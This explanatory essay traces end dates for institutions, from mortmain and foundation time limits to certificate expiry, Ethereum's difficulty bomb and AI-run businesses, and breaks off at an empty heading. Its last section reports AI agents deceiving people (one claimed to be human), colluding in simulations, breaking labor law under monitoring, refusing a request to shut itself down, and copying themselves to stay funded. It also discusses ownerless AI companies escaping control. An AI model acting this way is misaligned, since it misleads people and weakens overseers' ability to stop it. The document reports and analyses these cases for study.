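Monasteries and their donors found ways around the statute. A landowner could let a monastery sue him for the land and then fail to defend the case, until Parliament closed this route in 1285. Donors also gave land to individuals who held it for a monastery's benefit, and Parliament extended the ban to these arrangements in 1391. The Crown sold licenses that exempted gifts from the ban. The statutes did not affect land the church already held. Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540.

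Later critics objected more to founders' control than to lost income. The French economist and official Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot argued in a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie* that a founder cannot know what society will need centuries later, and that the people who run his foundation do not inherit his enthusiasm. If everyone who ever lived still had a tomb, he wrote, the living would have to dig up the tombs to find farmland. He concluded that governments could abolish old foundations or put their money to other uses.

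John Stuart Mill argued in an 1833 essay that a founder's instructions should bind only as far ahead as a prudent person could foresee. After that, the state could change the purpose but should still use the money for the public's benefit. In 1869 he defended endowments, arguing that they can pay for things the majority does not yet value. Under Mill's rule, the fund would outlast the founder's control, but someone would still have to decide when the original purpose was out of date.

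### The forty-year limit that Congress dropped

Mill's rule would have changed what old endowments did, whereas some American legislators wanted to limit how long foundations could exist. In 1954 a congressional committee recommended a limit of 10 to 25 years, but the recommendation was not adopted. In 1965 the Treasury reported serious abuses at a minority of foundations, but it preferred to stop those abuses directly rather than limit foundations' lifespans.

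By 1969 foundations had few supporters in Congress. The Ford Foundation had just given $131,000 to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy, who had been assassinated the year before, according to *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020). A congressman from Brooklyn testified that a rival with his own foundation had campaigned against him by announcing its grants to churches, synagogues and community groups.

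In 1969 the Senate Finance Committee added a 40-year limit on foundations to the tax reform bill. Its *Summary of H.R. 13270, Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969) gives two reasons. Foundations that lasted forever might gain too much influence over the economy and the government. Donors had also received tax deductions because their gifts would serve charity, so the committee asked why foundations should not eventually spend the gifts themselves as well as the income.

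The limit applied to a foundation's tax exemption. For existing foundations the 40 years would have begun on 1 January 1970, so from 2010 they would have paid tax like ordinary taxpayers, and new gifts to them would no longer have been deductible. A foundation could have avoided this by giving all its assets to a publicly supported charity, by becoming one itself, or by becoming an operating foundation, which runs its own programs. A foundation willing to pay the tax could have continued forever.

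Senator Albert Gore Sr. had wanted a 25-year limit, and Capital Research Center's *Some past proposed specific time limits on tax benefits for private foundations* describes the 40-year limit as a compromise. The Senate rejected it on the floor. According to the Capital Research Center, the Rockefeller Foundation credited Senator Walter Mondale with a key role in defeating it. Fishman notes that nobody had produced evidence that foundations' economic power was growing dangerously, and that the limit has not come back.

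### Why a 5 percent payout does not end a fund

The 1969 act did require foundations to spend some money every year. Until then, a foundation whose assets produced no current income did not have to give anything away, although its donor had deducted the full value of the gift. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule* reports that the new minimum was the foundation's net income or 6 percent of its assets, whichever was higher. Congress lowered the percentage to 5 in 1976 and dropped the income test in 1981. According to Gary (2024), a foundation must now distribute 5 percent of its investment assets each year.

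Suppose a foundation starts with $100 million, earns 7 percent a year and pays out 5 percent of its opening balance each year. It ends the first year with $102 million, and at 2 percent annual growth the fund doubles in 35 years. Even if it earned nothing, the fund would survive, because each payout is a share of what is left. After 50 years without any return, it would still have $7.7 million.

Inflation can shrink such a fund without ending it. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the fund loses about 1 percent of its purchasing power annually and has 61 percent of it left after 50 years. Meckstroth points out that a foundation must earn the payout percentage plus inflation to preserve its endowment.

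The table compares the 5 percent rule with two plans that would use up the same fund through equal annual payments. It leaves out inflation, taxes and fees.

| Plan for $100 million earning 7% | First payment | Total paid in 20 years | Total paid in 40 years | Left after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 5% of the fund each year | $5.0 million | $121 million | $302 million | $221 million |
| Close after 40 years | $7.5 million | $150 million | $300 million | $0 |
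| Close after 20 years | $9.4 million | $189 million | $189 million | $0 |

The permanent fund pays out slightly more in total over 40 years than the fund that closes after 40 years, and it still has $221 million left. The closing fund's advantage is that it makes larger payments for the first 21 years.

Meckstroth found that between 1982 and 1987 foundations' assets grew by 56 percent after inflation and their charitable spending by 38 percent. In 1987 foundations together spent 46 percent more than the required minimum, but their assets had still grown since 1982 because their investments had done so well.

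The smallest foundations tended to spend the largest shares, partly because many received new gifts and passed them on within a year. Less than half a percent of foundations had at least $100 million, but they held 52 percent of the assets. *The 5 Percent Foundation Payout Requirement May Be a Floor*, an article on the advocacy site Inequality.org, says most foundations pay out close to the minimum. If that is right, these foundations should grow faster than their predecessors did at the same rate of return.

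### The rule against perpetuities

The law generally allows a charity to hold property forever, but for a long time it was stricter with families. In a family trust, a trustee manages money for the people the founder names. Under the rule against perpetuities, a future gift was void unless it was certain from the start that the right to it would be settled within 21 years after the death of somebody alive when the gift was made.

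Suppose a woman dies in 1950 and leaves a trust that pays income to her son for life and then to his widow for life. When the widow dies, the capital goes to any of his descendants still alive. The son could later marry a woman born in 1951, who might live until 2040. By then the son and every relative who was alive in 1950 might have been dead for more than 21 years. The gift to the descendants was therefore void, even if the son was happily married in 1950 to a woman his own age.

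Such results brought the rule into disrepute, and about half the states now have some version of a law that lets courts wait up to 90 years to see what happens. But Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, explain that the rule also had a sensible purpose, which was to let people provide for relatives they knew and for the next generation until it grew up. Beyond that, as the English lawyer Arthur Hobhouse put it in 1871, "the wisest judgment is constantly baffled by the course of events". Once the period was over and all the beneficiaries were known, they could agree to end the trust, whatever the founder had wanted, but the rule did not require them to.

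### How states repealed it

In 1986 Congress gave families a reason to want trusts that never end. It taxed gifts that skip a generation but exempted the first $1 million from each donor. The exemption lasts as long as the trust does, and Congress left it to state law to limit how long a trust can last.

The exemption can be worth a great deal. In one lawyer's illustration, a $1 million trust that grows by 5 percent a year after income tax reaches $131.5 million after a century if the family spends none of it. If the family paid the 1986 tax every 25 years, only $10.4 million would remain. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubt the illustration's assumptions but use it to show the effect of compound growth.

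Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had already abolished the rule against perpetuities for other reasons when Delaware did so in 1995. The official summary of Delaware's bill said that those three states had gained an advantage in attracting trust money. By the end of 2004, twenty states allowed perpetual trusts. Some kept a limit in name only, such as 1,000 years in Utah and Wyoming. State legislatures hardly debated whether the old rule still served a purpose.

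Sitkoff and Schanzenbach measured the effect using the annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal regulators. They used difference-in-differences, the method Quandt and Jones applied to sunset laws, and adjusted for economic conditions and other changes in trust law. Through 2003, abolishing the rule raised a state's reported trust assets by an average of about $6 billion, or 20 percent. Since 17 states abolished the rule in the period studied, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimate that roughly $100 billion had moved, a tenth of all reported trust assets.

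The true figure could be lower, because some of the money probably came from states in the comparison group. If all of it came in equal amounts from the 33 states that kept the rule, each of them would have lost about $2 billion and each state that abolished the rule would have gained about $4 billion, which together make up the $6 billion difference. About $67 billion would have moved in total. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach describe their figure as only a point estimate.

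The evidence that the tax law caused the movement is stronger. *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2006) found that abolishing the rule brought a state no extra trust business before the 1986 tax. The later gains went only to states that did not tax the income of out-of-state trusts. These states therefore earned no direct tax revenue from the new business, unlike the states that competed for corporate charters.

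Banks and trust companies, which earned the fees, lobbied to abolish the rule against perpetuities for trusts. The people who might have defended the rule were mostly the descendants of trust founders, and many had not yet been born. According to *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2008), nearly half the states had by then abolished the rule for trusts or come close to it.

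### Founders who chose an end date

Some founders have set limits that the law did not require. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told the trustees of the Rosenwald Fund in 1928 to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He expected later generations to produce their own donors, who would understand the needs of their time better than he could. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before his deadline.

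Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, founded Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982. Its board decided in 2002 to spend the whole endowment. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, having given away about $8 billion.

Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that the Gates Foundation would close on 31 December 2045 and that it expected to spend more than $200 billion by then, about twice what it had given in its first 25 years. It had previously planned to close 20 years after his death. Gates would be 90 at the new closing date, so he may not live to oversee the closure.

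In all three cases the founder was alive when the foundation adopted its end date. Trustees who choose their own successors have less reason to vote for closure once the founder has died, since they would be giving up their own positions.

### Whether to spend it all

The main argument for spending down is that some problems get worse with delay. A foundation that invests $10 million at 7 percent instead of giving it away will have about $39 million in 20 years, or $21 million at today's prices if inflation is 3 percent. Giving the money now is better only if $10 million does more good today than $21 million would then. That may well be true of vaccines, because a child who dies of measles cannot benefit from a later grant. It may not be true of research on a disease that scientists barely understand, since better tools could make later grants more productive.

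Closure also lets people who knew the founder spend the money, and removes the temptation to protect the endowment at the expense of the work. However, a foundation that closes loses its experienced staff, some of whom will leave early, and cannot respond to problems that appear afterward.

The Rosenwald Fund helped communities across the South build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children. The economists Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder found in 2011 that the schools accounted for a sizable part of the gains in education that rural Black southerners made between the world wars. But the school program ended in 1932, long before the fund closed, and a permanent foundation could have spent as quickly on schools. The finding therefore supports early spending more than closure. Comparing foundations that close with those that continue would not settle whether closure improves results, because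 founders who choose to close may differ in other ways that affect how well their grants work.

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* opposes a compulsory end date. It questions why the limit should be 20 years rather than 30 or 70, and argues that if the aim is to follow the donor's wishes strictly, the law might as well make people give everything away while they are alive. The Roundtable represents donors, who have an interest in keeping the choice, but any single limit would treat a scholarship fund and an emergency relief fund alike. The paper was responding to a writer who had suggested different life spans for foundations with different purposes.

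A founder who chooses the closing date can also plan the wind-down. The Gates Foundation pays for vaccines and disease programs that will continue after 2045 only if governments or other donors take them over. It has given those governments and donors 20 years' notice, whereas Texas allows one year for a wind-down.

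## Expiry dates in computer networks: web certificates and Ethereum's difficulty bomb

When a Texas agency reaches its end date, officials still have to close its accounts and hand over its files, but software can enforce an end date by itself. A browser compares the end date on a website's certificate with the computer's clock. If the date has passed, the browser shows the visitor a warning instead of the page, and the website's operator cannot request an extension from the browser.

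### What a web certificate proves

A TLS certificate is a file that a website presents to prove its identity and set up an encrypted connection. It holds the site's name, its public key, an end date and the digital signature of a certificate authority, an organization that browser makers trust to issue certificates. The browser checks the name, the signature and the date, and the server must prove that it holds the matching private key, which the site keeps secret.

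A thief who copies a bank's private key can pose as the bank to anyone whose traffic he can intercept, for instance on a café's wireless network. A certificate can also remain valid after the facts it records have changed. A company that sells its domain name, for example, may still hold a valid certificate and key for it. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) measured events that let an outsider impersonate a domain in this way and found that they affected more than 15,000 new domains a day.

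### Why revoking a bad certificate often fails

An authority can revoke a certificate, which means canceling it before its end date. Industry rules sometimes require it to do so within 24 hours. But it can't recall copies already issued, as APNIC's *What’s going on with certificate revocation?* (2022) explains. The web server can go on presenting its copy, so each visitor's browser has to learn of the revocation from somewhere else.

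A browser can download lists of revoked certificates, which may be out of date, or ask the authority about each certificate it receives. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the proposal behind the current limits on certificates, describes the problems with asking. A single page may load material from many domains, so the browser may have to wait for dozens of answers, some of which never come. The queries can also reveal which sites a person visits. Refusing to connect whenever an answer was missing would break many working sites, so browsers have usually connected anyway. An attacker who can intercept a visitor's traffic can therefore block the query, and the browser will usually accept a revoked certificate.

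Browser makers can act quickly in a serious case. On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne reported eight certificates from the Indian authority eMudhra whose private keys anyone could work out in under a second. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), each key was a number below 256, when it should have been a random number more than 100 digits long. Six of the eight were intermediate certificates for signing the certificates of individual websites, so an attacker could have forged a certificate for any site. Chrome and Firefox blocked them the same day. The Indian Express' *Why Google, Mozilla, other browsers blocked eMudhra certificates over security lapse* reports that users did not have to update or restart their browsers.

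Other software is harder to reach. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, expected the cleanup to take a long time, according to Mediasat's *Вісім сертифікатів TLS із примітивними ключами поставили під загрозу безпеку інтернету* (2026). He cited internet-connected devices, forgotten Linux machines and programs that carry their own lists of trusted authorities.

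### The move to shorter lifetimes

An expiry date takes effect even on a machine nobody maintains, provided its clock is right and its software checks the date. A revoked certificate keeps working on machines that have not received notice of the revocation, whereas an expired one stops working unless someone has replaced it. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and makers of browsers and other software, has therefore repeatedly shortened the maximum lifetime of certificates. Its first rules, in force from 2012, set a limit of 60 months and scheduled a later cut to 39. By 2025 the limit was 398 days.

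In April 2025 the Forum voted on Apple's proposal to reduce the limit in stages to 47 days. Twenty-five authorities voted for it, none against, and five abstained. All four software makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. Help Net Security's *IT bosses are confident they’ve found the certificates they don’t know about* (2026) gives the dates in the table. The last two columns assume that a site uses each certificate until it expires, that theft is equally likely at any point in the certificate's life, and that revocation has no effect.

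| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Renewals per year | Average time a stolen key stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 24 days |

The protection also depends on the site making a new key at each renewal. If it keeps the old key, the thief can use that key with the new certificate, because the certificate is public. Ma and colleagues estimated that cutting the limit by 77 percent, from 398 days to 90, would reduce outsiders' access to valid keys by 75 percent.

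The new limits would not have solved eMudhra's problem, because they apply to the certificates of individual sites. Anyone with an issuing key could have signed new ones.

The 200-day limit is now in force, and the largest changes are still to come. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, has used a 90-day default since 2015. According to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), the default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in 2028. Sites can already choose six-day certificates.

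Website owners have no vote in the Forum, and the certificate authorities depend on the browser makers. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2024) states that the rules do not bind authorities until software suppliers adopt and enforce them. Browser makers can also set end dates on their own. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting authorities that sign with one common type of key, as part of preparing for quantum computers. Chrome users will then see a full-page warning when they visit a site that still relies on such an authority.

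### Renewal without review

Few organizations could replace every certificate eight times a year by hand. If a company had 500 certificates and its staff forgot one renewal in 500, they would cause about one outage a year under the 398-day limit and nearly eight under the 47-day limit.

Automatic renewal removes most of that work. A program on the web server asks the authority for a new certificate, and the authority replies with a code. The program puts the code on the site or in the domain's address records, which only someone who controls the domain could do. The authority checks for the code and issues the certificate, and the program installs it. Let's Encrypt advises renewing after about two-thirds of the lifetime, which for a 64-day certificate leaves three weeks to fix a failure. A script set to renew every 80 days would leave the site without a valid certificate for 16 days.

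According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day certificate lifetime in 2015 partly because that was short enough to push people toward automation but still long enough for them to renew by hand.

Many organizations have not automated most of their certificate renewals. In a July 2026 survey of 500 senior IT and security leaders for Sectigo, a certificate authority, 61 percent automated half or fewer of their renewals, and only 4 percent automated more than 90 percent. The same share, 61 percent, reported a certificate-related outage or incident in the previous year. Sectigo has a commercial interest in finding that companies need help. The old 398-day limit also applied for most of the year the survey covered, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of shorter lifetimes. More frequent renewals will create more chances for mistakes.

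An automatic renewal checks only that the applicant controls the domain. A shop that closed years ago can keep renewing its certificate as long as the server runs and a stored credit card pays for the domain. A fraudulent site can get a certificate for its own name as easily as a bank can. Unlike Texas reviewers assessing an agency, certificate authorities do not ask whether a site still serves a purpose, and most people would not want them to have that power.

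Some certificates also record the organization behind a site. The 2025 schedule requires authorities to recheck that information at least every 398 days instead of every 825, but this check too confirms only who the owner is.

Automation may even remove an informal review. An administrator who renewed a certificate by hand once a year had a chance to ask whether anybody still used the server, which she loses if a program renews it every month. The loss is probably small, since a busy administrator had every reason to renew first and ask later, and manual renewal also caused outages.

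Authorities do sometimes decide who may have a certificate. LB.ua's *СЗР* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Ukraine's foreign intelligence service claimed more than 20,000 Russian domains had lost certificates from GlobalSign, an international authority, because foreign companies were revoking them. The service represents one side in a war, so its figure needs independent confirmation. Expiry alone would not have singled out Russian sites, so GlobalSign would have had to decide to revoke their certificates.

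### The O2 failure of December 2018

At 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network, and the software stopped working. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the failure lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* gives a British total of about 32 million, including customers of companies that resold O2's service, and reports that tens of millions of SoftBank customers in Japan were also affected. Daffron and Quantrill's *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (2018) reports that the outage affected people in more than 11 countries.

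Ericsson's programmers had written the certificate into the software, and O2 did not know it was a risk. O2's engineers and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a working fix. Ofcom concluded that O2 had broken no rules, because O2 could not realistically have found the fault in advance.

The network was just as useful after the certificate expired at 4:30 as it had been before. A Texas agency would have had a review beforehand and a wind-down period afterward, but O2 got neither. The Forum's schedule probably would not cover this certificate, since its rules apply only to certificates that browsers and similar software trust by default, not to those that companies issue for internal use.

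On the evening of 31 August 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers could not reach their email. Error messages pointed to an expired internal certificate, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-365-Ausfall wegen abgelaufenem Zertifikat* (2026), but Microsoft blamed only an authentication component.

### How the difficulty bomb worked

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers store in identical copies without a central owner. Until 2022 it relied on mining, in which computers raced to solve a puzzle and the winner added the next block of transactions and earned new coins. Its developers planned from early on to replace mining with proof of stake, in which people put up coins as a deposit for the right to add blocks and lose some of it if they cheat. Miners had strong reason to resist the change because they had invested in expensive equipment.

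The developers therefore put an end date on mining. Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag write that this "difficulty bomb" was meant to stop miners from hindering the switch and to keep the developers working on it.

The software normally made the puzzle harder when blocks came quickly and easier when they came slowly, which kept them about 13 seconds apart. The bomb added 2 to the power of (n − 2) to the difficulty of every block, where n is the block number divided by 100,000 and rounded down. This amount doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every 15 days at normal speed. At block 1,000,000 it was 256, too little to notice. At block 4,000,000 it was about 275 billion.

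Once the extra difficulty outgrew the ordinary correction, blocks took longer and longer to arrive. Fortune (2022) describes the intended end as an "Ice Age" in which mining becomes impossible and the chain freezes. The extra difficulty doubled after a set number of blocks rather than days, so the doublings came further apart as the chain slowed, and users would have had weeks of worsening service before it froze.

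Developers could delay the freeze with a software upgrade that subtracted a fixed number from the block number, so that the difficulty formula treated the chain as younger. Each computer's operator then had to install the new version. The Ethereum Foundation (2022) lists five such upgrades before the last one, Gray Glacier.

| Upgrade | Date | Further delay |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | October 2017 | 3,000,000 blocks |
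| Constantinople | February 2019 | 2,000,000 blocks |
| Muir Glacier | January 2020 | 4,000,000 blocks |
| London | August 2021 | 700,000 blocks |
| Arrow Glacier | December 2021 | 1,000,000 blocks |
| Gray Glacier | June 2022 | 700,000 blocks |

Gray Glacier set the bomb back by 700,000 blocks, or seven doublings, which cut the extra difficulty to 1/128 of its previous size. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Gray Glacier Upgrade* (2022) reports that the time between blocks returned to 13 seconds. Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, which ended mining and left the bomb with no effect.

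### Pressure or chore?

The six delays add up to 11.4 million blocks, or about 4.7 years at normal speed. A commenter on *EIP-5133*, the proposal for the last delay, complained that the text should admit that major upgrades were "5 years overdue". The people who were late also controlled the deadline and could move it with little trouble. Three of the upgrades, Muir Glacier, Arrow Glacier and Gray Glacier, only postponed the bomb. Morris (2021) noted in *Ethereum update defuses ‘difficulty bomb’ that could have stopped Ether crypto mining* that Arrow Glacier would not affect investors. Developers barely mentioned Gray Glacier on their next call, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Activates ‘Grey Glacier’ Hard Fork, Merge Likely in September*.

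The bomb's final date matched the switch because the developers chose it to fit their plans. If testing had gone badly that summer, they would very likely have postponed the bomb a seventh time, so it did not force them to finish.

The difficulty bomb put more pressure on miners to accept Ethereum's switch to proof of stake. Miners who opposed the switch could otherwise have refused to upgrade and carried on as before, but the bomb meant they had to write a version of the software without it and persuade others to use that version. Some miners did this after the switch, but most users, exchanges and applications stayed with the main chain. They might have done so without the bomb, since they had supported the switch for years, and nobody can say how many miners the bomb discouraged.

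The bomb also gave whoever wrote an upgrade some of the leverage that comes with drafting a must-pass bill. The London upgrade delayed the bomb and began destroying a share of the transaction fees that had previously gone to miners, so a miner who rejected the fee change also had to do without the delay.

### Programs that die unless told to live

Ethereum's developers had to intervene every year or so to keep mining going. The computer scientist Roy Sterritt proposed a much shorter interval in *Apoptotic Computing*, a 2011 article in the journal *Computer*. He took the idea from apoptosis, the process by which cells in the body destroy themselves. A cell dies this way if it stops receiving survival signals from its surroundings. Sterritt argued that software should likewise shut itself down unless it regularly receives a signal to keep running. Expiring permissions for AI agents rest on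 a similar idea.

Requiring a stay-alive signal can stop a program that its owner has lost track of, which revocation cannot do. It also makes the program depend on the connection that carries the signal. Suppose each program expects a signal every ten minutes and shuts down after missing three in a row. If each signal has an independent 1 percent chance of getting lost, one or two of 10,000 programs would shut down by accident each day. But lost signals are rarely independent, and a half-hour network failure could shut down all 10,000 at once, much as one expiry date shut down O2.

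Someone also needs to think before sending the signal. If a second program sends it automatically, as with certificate renewal, the first program keeps running for as long as the second one does. The miners were able to remove the bomb, so the program must be unable to remove its own shutdown rule.

Some blockchain programs, by contrast, keep running by default. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that anyone can run by paying a fee. Its author can include a way to stop or change it. If he does not, or gives up that control, neither he nor a court can switch it off. The best-known case is Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hid where coins came from. Its developers gave up control of its main contracts in 2020. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, but the contracts kept working for anyone who used them. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled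 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can control are not property.

Such a contract has no end date, no owner to persuade and no budget to cut, and it depends only on the blockchain. In principle, the operators of most of the computers on the network could agree to an upgrade that disables it. A similar Ethereum upgrade in 2016 recovered coins that an attacker had taken from a program called The DAO. A minority refused the upgrade and still runs the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

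## AI agents and organizations run by AI

Smart contracts such as Tornado Cash's can run without an owner, but they only follow the steps their programmers wrote, whereas an AI agent works out its own steps toward a goal. With an email account, a payment card and some instructions, an agent can order goods, negotiate with suppliers and start other agents to help it, and may keep doing so for months. Switching off the agent doesn't necessarily end what it started, because its accounts, contracts and helper agents can outlast it.

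### What agents were running by late 2026

Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, two founders based in Helsinki, built two automated biology labs and then told an AI agent to build another. According to The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026), the agent is coordinating a budget of roughly $500,000, buying instruments and instructing contractors. The article also describes a start-up that had a drug in animal tests but no employees. These accounts come from founders and investors, who benefit when AI companies sound advanced, so they are better evidence of what people are attempting than of how well it works.

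In a smaller trial in 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the start-up Andon Labs to let a version of Claude manage a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and put another agent above the shopkeeper as chief executive, and The Decoder reports that the business became profitable.

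That profit depended partly on the customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Agents have done better with narrow tasks. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' personal belongings on an office marketplace for a week in December 2025. They made 186 deals. Each agent acted for one employee with $100 to spend, and the employees handed over the goods themselves, so the agents were not running an organization.

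### The store in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to turn a profit. It chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off.

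After five months the balance had fallen to $61,186, according to *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (The Indian Express). *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) puts the store's revenue and the cost of the AI at about $20,000 each. If the revenue went into the balance, the store spent about $59,000 from it.

The real costs must have been higher. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would together have earned roughly $33,000. These two items exceed $59,000, before any stock or AI costs. Andon Labs was probably paying some of the bills separately, in which case the loss was larger than the fall in the balance.

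In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had become the first AI boss known to have fired a human employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The store's logs, which Time magazine reviewed, show that the decision was less independent than the announcement suggested. Luna had written an employee handbook but lost track of it, and reread it only when a member of the lab's staff prompted it. It then recommended a formal warning. Luna recommended dismissal only after the staff member asked it to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit", which Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, conceded was a leading question. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

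The lab also keeps legal control. It owns the store through a subsidiary, signed the three-year lease and formally employs the workers, so the workers would still have an employer and the landlord would still have a tenant if the lab switched Luna off. A monitoring system alerts staff when Luna breaks its instructions, and the lab has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labor law.

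Petersson says agents are running real businesses without a single human decision-maker, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except to market the lab. The trial can be both useful evidence and good publicity, but it shows an agent managing a shop under supervision, backed by a company that can absorb the losses.

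The lab's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. It passed a labor inspection, but *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the agent's stranger purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

Another of the lab's agents, Vendo, took customer orders from about 25 Fortune editors and reporters in a trial before the magazine's conference in June. It refused when one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, which Petersson jokingly attributed to a "self-preservation instinct". A simpler explanation is that Vendo was guarding against tricks. Fortune's staff had tried to fool it throughout the trial, and it also rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. A shop that any customer could close by asking would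 be badly designed. A better test would be whether the agent obeys the same request from its operators, and whether they can stop it if it doesn't.

In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform that lets customers have the lab's agents run their companies. *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes it as a research preview with a waiting list. The lab says automated monitoring is its top priority, but commercial pressure may discourage restraint. Petersson says more ruthless models made more money in the lab's tests, and some models colluded and behaved deceptively in its simulated vending business.

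### Agents that pay their own way

Luna depends on a sponsor, but some developers want agents that don't. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a research project on AI systems that support themselves, states that such an agent's expected revenue must at least match its operating costs. It suggests freelance work, trading and online content as sources of income. Cryptocurrency wallets would help because whoever holds the key controls the money, so the agent would not need a bank to accept it as a customer.

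The best-known attempt is Automaton, an open-source template from a project called Conway. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, an agent built on it checks its wallet as it works, cuts back when the balance runs low and stops at zero. Sigil, the developer, describes the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing" and says the agent can also copy itself. These sources describe the design but do not show that any Automaton has covered its costs over a sustained period. On the reported figures, Luna's entire revenue would have covered only its AI bill.

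Running out of money is a kind of end date, but it depends only on whether the agent has funds, so an agent running a profitable fraud could continue. A person could also top up the agent's wallet, or the agent could fund itself from investments, as a foundation does. Luna's AI costs about $48,000 a year. A $1 million fund earning 5 percent a year would cover that indefinitely, even if the agent had no customers.

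### A company with no members

An agent that supports itself would still have trouble signing a lease, because the law does not treat software as a person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested using a limited liability company, or LLC, to get around this in a 2014 article, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. An LLC is a legal person that can own property and make contracts. Its owners, called members, write most of its rules in a private operating agreement.

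In Bayern's argument, a person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns. If the company survives her departure, it can act on the program's decisions, and no human has a member's right to overrule them. The program never becomes a legal person, since it acts through the LLC, which already is one.

The main difficulty is that LLC laws usually end a company with no members. The uniform act that many states have adopted does so after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that a founder could remove the 90-day rule through the operating agreement, because it is not on the act's list of rules that such an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer rejects this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Legislators wrote these laws for companies with members, and a judge might well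 refuse to let a private agreement create a company that nobody owns.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible. He thought they would suit criminals, because a company without human controllers has nobody to imprison and can move its legal home when one place becomes hostile. He also doubted that states would stop allowing them, since states earn fees by offering lenient company law. New Jersey's success with such laws in the 1890s supports his doubt, although a company that nobody controls would bring a state far less business than General Electric did.

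Some practical obstacles would remain even if Bayern is right about the statutes. Banks generally ask which humans own or control a company before opening an account. States dissolve companies that stop filing annual reports and paying fees, but an agent could probably manage the filings, and the state checks only that the form has arrived, not whether anyone is in charge. A 2021 law would have required most companies to tell the Treasury which people own or control them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

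A 2021 Wyoming law lets certain blockchain organizations become LLCs and dissolves any that approve no proposals and take no action for a year. This rule would end an abandoned organization, but an AI agent that kept acting would never trigger it.

Several states have denied legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws do little about Bayern's company, because the legal person there is the LLC. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do more, since it would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's officers or directors.

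The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a company can have a human member who approves whatever an agent proposes. This is legal today without any unusual reading of the statutes. Unlike Bayern's arrangement, though, it keeps a person who can be sued, questioned or persuaded to close the business, and if she dies, her heirs or their lawyers will have to decide what to do with it.

### Permissions that lapse

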